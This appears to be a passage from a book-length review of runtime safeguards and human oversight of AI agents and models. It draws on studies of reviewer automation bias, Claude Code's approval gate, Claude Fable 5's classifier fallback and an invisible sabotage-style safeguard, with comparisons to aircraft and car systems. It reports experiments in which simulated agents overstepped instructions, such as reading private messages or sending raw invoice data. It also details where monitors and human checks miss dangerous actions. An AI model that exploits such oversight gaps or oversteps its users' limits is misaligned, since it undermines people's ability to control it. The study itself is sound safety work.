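In *AIR* and *LiSA*, a language model writes the new rules. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models repair the software around an agent. Six large models each studied failures of a much smaller agent and wrote patches for it. A patch could add information before the agent made a decision, change or block an action, or start a recovery when the agent got stuck. The experiment measured how many tasks the agent completed rather than its safety, but a faulty patch to a safety rule could go unnoticed in the same way.

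The agent completed 203 of 500 simulated household tasks without patches, but only 177 with patches from Gemini-3.5-Flash. Patches from the other five models raised its success rate by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Gemini's patches helped with online shopping and database tasks, so the agent's average success rate across the three kinds of task stayed at 44.3%.

Shao and colleagues argue that the large models wrote plausible patches but couldn't tell whether they worked, because they never reran the agent. The team trained a smaller model to write patches and rewarded it based on how the agent's results changed when the agent repeated all its tasks, including those it had previously completed. This raised average success to 53.6%. In a harder test, each patch writer saw ten failures from each kind of task, and the team tried its patches on the remaining 1,270 tasks. The trained model's patches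 raised success by 8.9 points, while patches from two much larger untrained models lowered it by 4.3 and 0.4 points.

Even the trained model's patches lowered success on tasks that involved two objects, from 47.5% to 39.3%, although they raised overall success on the household tasks from 40.6% to 53.2%. Someone who mainly needed the agent for two-object tasks would have been better off without the patches.

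Training the agent itself raised average success from 44.3% to 59.2%, more than patches did, and a new set of patches for the retrained agent raised it to 64.2%. Changing the model can achieve more than changing the software around it, but these figures cover only three kinds of task and don't show whether training harmed the agent's other abilities. Training is also harder to undo selectively, because removing one unwanted effect usually means returning to the old model and losing the improvements too, whereas an operator can remove one faulty patch and keep the rest.

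### Checking what still works

*AutoSaddler* (2026) measures how many failures automatically generated patches fix and how many new ones they cause. Patches that steer an agent's behaviour, for example by adding text before it uses a tool, fixed 58% of the tasks the agent had been failing and broke 17% of those it had been passing. Patches that change what the agent's software can do fixed 55% and broke 8%.

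Such patches can help an agent that works poorly but easily harm one that works well. If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, a patch with the first pair of rates fixes 29 and breaks about 8. If it passes 90, the patch fixes about 6 and breaks about 15. At these rates, the patch does more harm than good once the agent passes more than about 77% of its tasks. The rates may change as an agent improves, and some of the apparent effects are probably chance differences between runs.

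The repair procedure in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) tests each patch on tasks that were not used to write it. To be accepted, a patch must reduce the fault it was meant to fix and keep the number of previously solved tasks that now fail below a limit. The procedure also records which tasks got worse and the conditions under which the repair applies.

The office could do something similar before it requires a manager to approve every second payment to a supplier within a month. A rule based on supplier and date would delay many legitimate payments and miss a duplicate made five weeks later. Testing the rule on last year's payments would reveal both problems, and the office might then decide to compare each reminder with the original invoice instead. Old records can't show how the assistant will respond to the new rule, so the office should first try it on payments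 that can wait and keep the old rule ready to restore.

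## Studies of people as the final arbiter

A rule that sends second payments to a manager prevents a duplicate only if the manager spots it. Many other designs rely on a person as the final check, such as a driver who takes the wheel, a programmer who approves a command, or an official who signs a decision. These people have nominal authority, meaning the rules allow them to overrule the system, but they have effective authority only if they can change what happens. To do that, they must notice the problem, understand it, and have enough time and an action that works.

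*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a similar list, and says that any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to affect the system, feedback about the system's state and a model of how the system behaves. The manager's goal is to pay each bill once. The manager also needs a button that stops the payment, access to the ledger, and the knowledge that the assistant sometimes mistakes reminders for invoices. If any of these is missing, the approval is a formality, which *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls "fictional human oversight".

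### Taking back control of a car

Suppose the car from the braking examples is driving itself at 20 m/s on a dry road when it detects an obstacle 60 m ahead and sounds an alarm. It needs 25 m to stop, so the driver has to brake within 1.75 seconds. The driver takes half a second to notice the alarm, 1.25 seconds to understand what is wrong and half a second to press the brake, for a total of 2.25 seconds. The car has covered 45 m by the time the driver brakes, which is too late to prevent a crash, and it hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h. An automatic gate with a delay of 0.2 seconds would have stopped the car 31 m short of the obstacle.

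The total of 2.25 seconds is realistic because it equals the average for urgent situations in a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 mean takeover times, measured from the warning or hazard to the driver's first intervention. Almost all used simulators. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72.

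Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while watching something hands-free added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over. They were 1.35 seconds slower with a long warning than with a short one, so a slow takeover may mean that the driver saw no need to hurry.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79, so some of them probably needed more than five. The paper reviews 100 articles and concludes that the seven seconds' warning common in this research may be too short. In ten experiments it compares, the recommended warnings averaged 8.65 seconds, of which drivers used 2.65 to take over and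 had 6 left to deal with the situation. A car at 120 km/h travels 288 m in 8.65 seconds, so it would have to detect the problem from that far away. Warning everyone much earlier doesn't solve this, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

These experiments probably overstate how well drivers respond to takeover requests. In a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory task while the car drove along a motorway, until a collision ahead triggered a request to take over. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started, and participants were told to respond at once. A driver on a real motorway may go for hours without a request and not expect one.

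In many partly automated cars, the driver must also notice the danger without a warning. Because there is no warning from which to measure reaction time, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) measures the time from the driver's first action to the moment the automation disengages. It also cites earlier findings that a fast takeover isn't necessarily safe, since a driver can brake or steer before understanding the situation.

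### Approving wrong actions and rejecting right ones

A reviewer usually has time to consider an agent's request to send an email, but may still approve one that shouldn't be sent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. The opposite error is to reject a correct suggestion. According to Kasneci and Kasneci, people in studies often accept incorrect recommendations from AI systems, and adding explanations doesn't reliably correct this.

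*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often human supervisors miss overreach and how often they block necessary actions. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

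Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested action that many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants approved about a third of the unrequested actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used clearer violations. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them violations. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, 20 participants approved 55.0% of the violations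 and rejected 8.3% of the legitimate requests.

Neither experiment had a group that did the same work without an agent, so the results show how often reviewers err but not how many of the errors came from trusting the agent.

### When problems are rare

Both experiments also contained far more bad requests than ordinary work does. Anthropic ran a test closer to normal conditions for its announcement that Claude Code's automatic gate would replace manual approval by default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time.

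| Experiment | Bad requests shown to each person | Bad requests stopped | Acceptable requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |

The pattern fits the idea that people stop looking when they seldom find anything, but the tasks also differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret computer commands. Stronger evidence comes from within Anthropic's study, where testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier.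 The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners of real code might do better. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the alternative.

Its usage figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the later announcement gives 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred deserved rejection. The same users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted before starting work. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

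Interviews and fault reports suggest why user review fails. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt had given the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. People are more likely to report problems than uneventful use, so these counts don't measure how often approval fails.

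In the off-switch game, deferring to a person became less worthwhile as the person's error rate rose, so there is little reason to defer to a reviewer who approves 86% of dangerous commands.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. An assistant that pays an office's invoices would normally not count as high-risk.

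Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. The article explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

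These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The article covers whether an overseer can notice and understand problems and has a working way to intervene. It sets no minimum for the time an overseer must have or the share of errors an overseer must catch. An overseer could still approve nearly everything, even if the provider supplied clear instructions and a working stop button.

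### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they require people to oversee algorithms effectively, which most people cannot do. His larger objection is that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms that might otherwise be rejected. An agency is allowed to use an algorithm with known faults because an official can overrule it. The official seldom catches the faults, so the harm continues, but the agency can cite the official's review as a safeguard, and the official takes the blame.

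Green and Amba Kak had made a similar argument in 2021 about the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Dobbe reports their warning that human oversight may rubber-stamp harmful applications, and adds that frontline staff may take the blame for failures they have little control over. The concern about blame also applies to the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash and the pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed.

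Participants in all three versions of Yan's experiment reported a high degree of control, including those who stopped the fewest unrequested actions. A feeling of control, or a signed form, is therefore poor evidence that anyone is exercising control.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approved the algorithm's use. He is writing about government decisions about people, where rejecting the algorithm is a real option. The implications of his argument are less clear for a programming agent whose users will run it with or without checks.

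### Better interfaces and training

People may review badly because they get bad information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with four interfaces and 20 participants for each.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
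| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to compare this with the instruction to send totals only.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, better arrangement reduced approvals of violations by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the rearranged version.

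Even with the best interface, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the violations when half of the requests they saw contained one. Each review also took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the short prompt. At that rate, the hundred approvals a programmer may face in a day would take 55 minutes. The participants would probably not have stayed this careful for long.

There is less evidence on training. Drivers were a second faster on a repeated takeover, which suggests that practice helps, but some of that gain may come from expecting the request. In the few studies that tested this, drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster. None of the experiments on approving agents' actions tested whether training helps.

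### Asking less often

If people tire of constant requests, a system can ask them only about important actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including approving a whole plan at once and screening actions by risk. Claude Code's gate now decides most cases itself and resumes asking the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

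Yan tested selective escalation with 44 participants. A language model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. They had fewer requests to consider and spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Yet they stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the group that had to approve everything. Blocking every referred action would have stopped all 7 unrequested ones, but also 3 of the 11 necessary ones.

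A third group of 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unrequested actions the group stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan assigned some of the third group's members after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so most of the failures weren't caused by bad rules.

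### Measuring the person and the machine together

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend testing reviewers by planting known errors among their cases and recording how many they catch and how long they spend. They also advise checking whether reviewers could change outcomes. Their reply to Green accepts much of his criticism, because an organisation would have to show that its reviewers can correct the system before relying on them.

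The test should cover the reviewer and the gate together, since good results for each alone don't show how often both miss the same command. In Anthropic's study, the gate blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the gate missed. If their errors had been independent, they would have blocked about 16.

These numbers give very different results depending on who has the final say:

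| Rule | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The gate decides alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either can block | 943 (89.6%) |
| The person decides whatever the gate flags | 137 (13.0%) |

The table's last row assumes that people would judge a flagged command as they judged an unflagged one. A warning would presumably make them more careful, though Yan's participants still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had referred to them. The gate's 89% also depends on how obvious the danger was. In the stress test described earlier, Claude Code's gate missed 81% of unsafe actions, so a careful person might have added much more in that test. The table leaves out acceptable commands, and letting either the person or the gate block a command would stop more of those.

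When Anthropic examined unsafe actions that its gate had let through, it found that the gate had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Sometimes the gate had counted the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent. A user who approves requests without reading them can therefore weaken the automatic gate as well.

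## Records of systems in use

In Anthropic's study, the research vendor planted the dangerous command, so everyone knew what the right decision had been. In ordinary use, somebody has to work out what would have happened without the intervention. That is fairly easy when a fighter aircraft was about to hit the ground, harder with a car, and harder still when a language model declined to answer a question.

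### An aircraft that pulls itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious student couldn't respond to a recorded cockpit warning to pull up or to an instructor in another aircraft, who ordered a recovery three times by radio. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system described earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who recount the rescue, note that the system had been in service for less than two years.

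During the dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, 3,000 feet lasts about three seconds.

An onboard computer continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the ground. The pilot keeps control as long as the path clears the terrain with time to spare. The computer only has to detect when a recovery will soon be too late, not whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or about to pull up anyway.

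The US Air Force has since credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Counting these saves requires judging whether each pilot would have crashed without help, and the system's design makes that easier. To avoid needless interventions, it acts only in the last 1.5 seconds or so before it would be too late to recover, so a pilot could have avoided the crash alone only by reacting within that time. If the system pulled up ten seconds early, it would annoy pilots more often, and nobody could be sure how many of its interventions had saved anyone.

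Several features of the task make this success possible. The ground doesn't move, and engineers have mapped it. They also understand the physics of flight well enough to predict a recovery a few seconds ahead, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every case. The main system is a trained pilot, who seldom flies towards the ground by mistake, so the fallback is rarely needed. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to existing confidence in the main controller, and warn against using it as a substitute. The office assistant has almost none of these advantages, since nobody has catalogued harmful emails or has a standard way to recover from one.

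To measure how often the system fails, the Air Force would have to count not just the pilots saved but also the equipped aircraft that hit the ground, including any in which the system was switched off or had disabled itself because of a faulty sensor. Even a perfect record couldn't rule out rare failures. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard, under which a failure counts as extremely improbable if it happens no more than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. No fighter fleet will ever fly that much, so engineers still need the proofs and tests described earlier.

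### Emergency brakes in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking does a similar job for drivers. Sensors measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and the car warns the driver, then brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. But other vehicles move unpredictably, and a sensor can mistake a harmless object for an obstacle. The equipment is in tens of millions of cars, too many for anyone to reconstruct each incident, so researchers compare the crash rates of cars with and without it.

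The largest comparison in the United States comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers pool their data with the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, and the research organisation MITRE analyses the data. The first PARTS study, in 2022, found that cars with emergency braking and collision warning had about half as many crashes in which they struck the vehicle in front. An update in January 2025 covered 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and found a 49% reduction, rising from 46% in the oldest cars to 52% in the newest. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by about 9%.

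A comparison like this has to allow for how much and where people drive. One common method uses crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind as a baseline, because these depend on traffic but hardly at all on the car's own emergency braking. Suppose a model without emergency braking strikes another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times it is struck from behind. If the same model with emergency braking strikes another vehicle 51 times for every 100 times it is struck, the system has apparently prevented 49% of the crashes in which the car would have struck another vehicle.

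The result applies to cars that have the equipment, whether or not the brakes ever acted. Some of the benefit comes from the warning, which prompts drivers to brake for themselves. Some may also come from cautious people being more likely to buy a car with the system, which researchers can partly adjust for. Such a study can provide convincing evidence that the systems prevented many thousands of crashes without identifying any of them. The F-16 record instead contains a handful of well-documented rescues and no large comparison group.

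Needless braking is much harder to count. If a car brakes for no reason and nobody hits it, there is no police report, so regulators learn about such events mainly from drivers' complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. That is roughly one complaint per 6,000 cars, but it is a poor measure of how often the cars braked wrongly, because most drivers probably don't report a brief scare, and some who do may not have noticed a real hazard.

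A software update can also introduce the fault. In late 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because an update could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. A problem that lasted a few days in a few thousand cars would barely show up in a crash study covering many model years.

False braking can make a system look safer under this method of comparison. In the example above, suppose that needless braking causes the equipped cars to be struck 105 times instead of 100. They now strike others 51 times for every 105 times they are struck, so the apparent reduction rises from 49% to 51%. The effect is small, but it overstates the benefit, so analysts need to check separately whether equipped cars are struck more often.

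### A language model that hands over to a weaker one

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has a gate that falls back to another language model. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it also has classifiers that flag requests in areas where the model could help someone do serious damage, mainly offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. At launch, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Anthropic considered this a far better experience for users than a refusal.

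Nobody has verified Opus 4.8 the way engineers verify a Simplex fallback. It reduces the danger because it is worse at the dangerous tasks, and it has its own safety checks. The newest model is therefore not necessarily the best fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in a later version flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

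The classifiers are smaller AI systems. Anthropic writes rules about what to stop and what to allow, creates training data from those rules, and trains the classifier on the data, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity requests to Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activations on every request, and a second model judges whatever the probe flags.

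Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored notes. For example, if an office manager asked for a summary of a laboratory supplier's catalogue, a page about toxins could trigger a fallback even though the manager had typed nothing about biology.

### What users and their programs are told

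Anthropic's apps notify users when the model switches and label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next.

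When a company connects its own software to Fable 5, it does not get the fallback by default, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The programming interface blocks the request and returns a reason for the refusal unless the developer has explicitly requested the fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that no setting turns the fallback on for a whole account, so a developer who requests it everywhere except on a "retry" button will still get refusals there.

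The interface also returns the same status code for a blocked request as for a successful one. A program that checks only this code can mistake a refusal for a normal answer, much as the agents in Singh's experiment accepted empty data from tools that had reported success. The developer has to check a separate field that gives the reason the model stopped.

It can be hard to tell which model wrote an answer. When a request to Fable 5 falls back to Opus partway through an answer, a marker shows where the switch happened. But later answers in the same conversation may go straight to Opus without a marker, and the marker may also be missing when the classifier blocks a streamed answer before its first word. Bricken and colleagues therefore tell developers to rely on the usage record, which lists every model that worked on a request. A company that logs only the model it requested will record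 Opus's answers as Fable 5's.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the same problem kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, which refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. The share of questions passed to Opus 4.8 varied widely between tests and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A score on such a test is a poor measure of Fable 5 itself, though it may accurately reflect what a customer would get.

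### The safeguard that users could not see

Only one of these safeguards was invisible, the one for requests for help with building the most advanced language models. Anthropic worried that such help could speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. The safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and against attempts to copy the model's abilities were visible from the start, although reports at the time differed on which safeguards were invisible.

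Under this safeguard, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering its activations or making small adjustments to its weights. This description comes from the original version of the system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the day after the launch. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Some reports put the share of traffic at 0.05%, but Willison's quotation and Fortune (2026) both give 0.03%.

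Anthropic reversed the decision within two days, after widespread criticism. According to the system card's list of changes for 11 June, flagged requests of this kind now fall back visibly to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, and expected it to produce very few false blocks. The company now calls this the wrong tradeoff and has apologised.

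If the original safeguard had stayed in place, outsiders could not have checked the claim about false blocks. A researcher whose harmless request triggered it would have received a poor answer and might have blamed the model or the question, so a lack of complaints would not have been evidence that the safeguard was accurate.

### What the fallback rates mean

Anthropic has published several figures about how often its classifiers intervene. No outside organisation has confirmed any of those in the table.

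| Published figure | What it counts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (June) | Sessions with at least one fallback | Anthropic's early data |
| About 0.03% (June) | Traffic affected by the invisible safeguard | Anthropic's estimate |
| About 85% fewer (August) | Fallbacks related to biology | Anthropic's own testing |
| 60% fewer (September) | False blocks in cybersecurity | Anthropic's own claim |

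The first figure appeared in the launch announcement, so it can't reflect much ordinary use. It is also an average over very different users. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 sessions, or 4%, included a fallback, and that biologists had 300 sessions, all among those 400. The model would then have fallen back in every biologist's session and in about 1% of everyone else's. These numbers are invented, but according to the announcement, most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back.

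The figure mixes justified interventions with mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-block rate either. As with Claude Code's gate, most interventions would be mistaken if dangerous requests were rare enough. Anthropic hasn't said how common dangerous requests are, and it may not know.

The company said openly that it was blocking too much biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered the possible misuse catastrophic and thought that refining the classifier first would delay the release by weeks or months. When the classifier flagged a student's question about cells, it was working as designed, and the student still got an answer from a weaker model.

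On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results or textbook biology. Requests about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules still fall back, so Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development.

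If the old and new versions faced similar requests, about 85% of the old fallbacks in biology were for requests that the company now allows. At most 15% would then count as justified under the new rules, and probably fewer, because the new version still uses the fallback for some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate, because raising its threshold would also have reduced fallbacks while causing more misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version. The detailed new rules make a real improvement plausible, but readers would need both miss rates to know how much of the drop came from better accuracy.

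The September figure has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false blocks, partly because a rule change lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) instead reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. The two figures would agree only if nearly all of those users' interventions had been false blocks.

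Anthropic's pricing offers another clue about false-block rates. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model began to answer. By September it charged for such blocks, including mistaken ones, in biology, frontier model development and attempts to copy the model, on the grounds that false blocks were rarest there. These blocks are still free in cybersecurity, which implies a higher false-block rate there, though Anthropic gave no numbers.

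False blocks also hurt the developer commercially. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to reduce them, and readers have reason to want it to publish the miss rate with each reduction.

### Inferring harm that did not happen

The three systems leave different traces when they fail.

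| System | How a miss comes to light | How a false block comes to light | How people estimate the harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | An equipped aircraft hits the ground | The pilot reports a needless pull-up | By reconstructing each dive |
| Emergency braking | The car hits something and police record it | The driver complains, or another car hits it from behind | By comparing cars with and without it |
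| Fable 5's fallback | Someone does harm and investigators trace it to an answer | The user sees the notice and objects | From tests before release and assumptions about misuse |

Aircraft and car crashes are hard to overlook, but when a classifier misses a dangerous request, the answer looks like any other. Harm may follow months later in another country, or never. Years without a known disaster would therefore be consistent with an excellent classifier, or with a poor one on a system that few dangerous people had tried to use.

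False blocks are easier to see in Fable 5 than in a car, because the user gets a notice each time and can report it. But hardly anyone will report a dangerous answer, so a developer that relied only on complaints would gradually loosen its classifier, as the office might if it relied only on staff reports.

The developer can do better by checking samples of its own traffic. Anthropic keeps requests to its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to find false blocks. If reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen blocked requests and judged each correctly, they could estimate the share that were harmless to within about 3 percentage points. Misses are much harder to measure this way. If one allowed request in 100,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain no dangerous ones about 90% of the time. Reviewers would have to search where they expected misses,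 which would not give a reliable overall rate.

Anthropic's main evidence on what its classifiers miss therefore comes from tests. In its cybersecurity evaluations before release, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress. The company set the model to block requests in these tests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so the results measure detection but not anything the fallback might have contributed.

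Even a perfect count of misses wouldn't show how much harm a system prevents. Researchers can compare cars that have emergency braking with millions of older cars that don't. The Air Force could compare crashes before and after it installed Auto GCAS. Anthropic can't responsibly switch off its biology classifier for a random half of its users to make a similar comparison. It would have to estimate how many people with dangerous intentions sent a flagged request, how much more Fable 5 would have helped them than Opus did, and how many would have succeeded. Some of them may also have asked another company's model the same question, and Anthropic has no record of those answers.

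## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators start from harm that occurred, usually with recordings of the minutes before it, whereas nobody can count the disasters that Fable 5's classifiers may have prevented.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sorts control errors into four types, which Dobbe applies to AI. A controller can take a wrong action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. An emergency brake would make these errors if it braked for a shadow, failed to brake for a pedestrian, braked too late, or released before the car stopped. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the controller's picture of the situation doesn't match reality. A controller can be a program or a person, and one accident may involve errors by several controllers.

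*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), applies Leveson's method to systems that contain AI. They stress that such a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. This is close to what happened in Tempe and San Francisco. The Boeing accidents began with a broken part, but the software then did what its designers had specified.

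### Boeing 737 MAX: a correction that kept coming back

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed down the nose of the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning, but it is still instructive for AI because it was an automatic corrective intervention, with the pilots as the fallback if it went wrong.

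The official Indonesian account, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report PT. Lion Mentari Airlines Boeing 737-8 (MAX)* (2019), explains why Boeing added the MCAS program. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor reported a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It was designed to act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

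The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. On Flight 610 it used the left one, which mechanics had installed the day before and which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore acted to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

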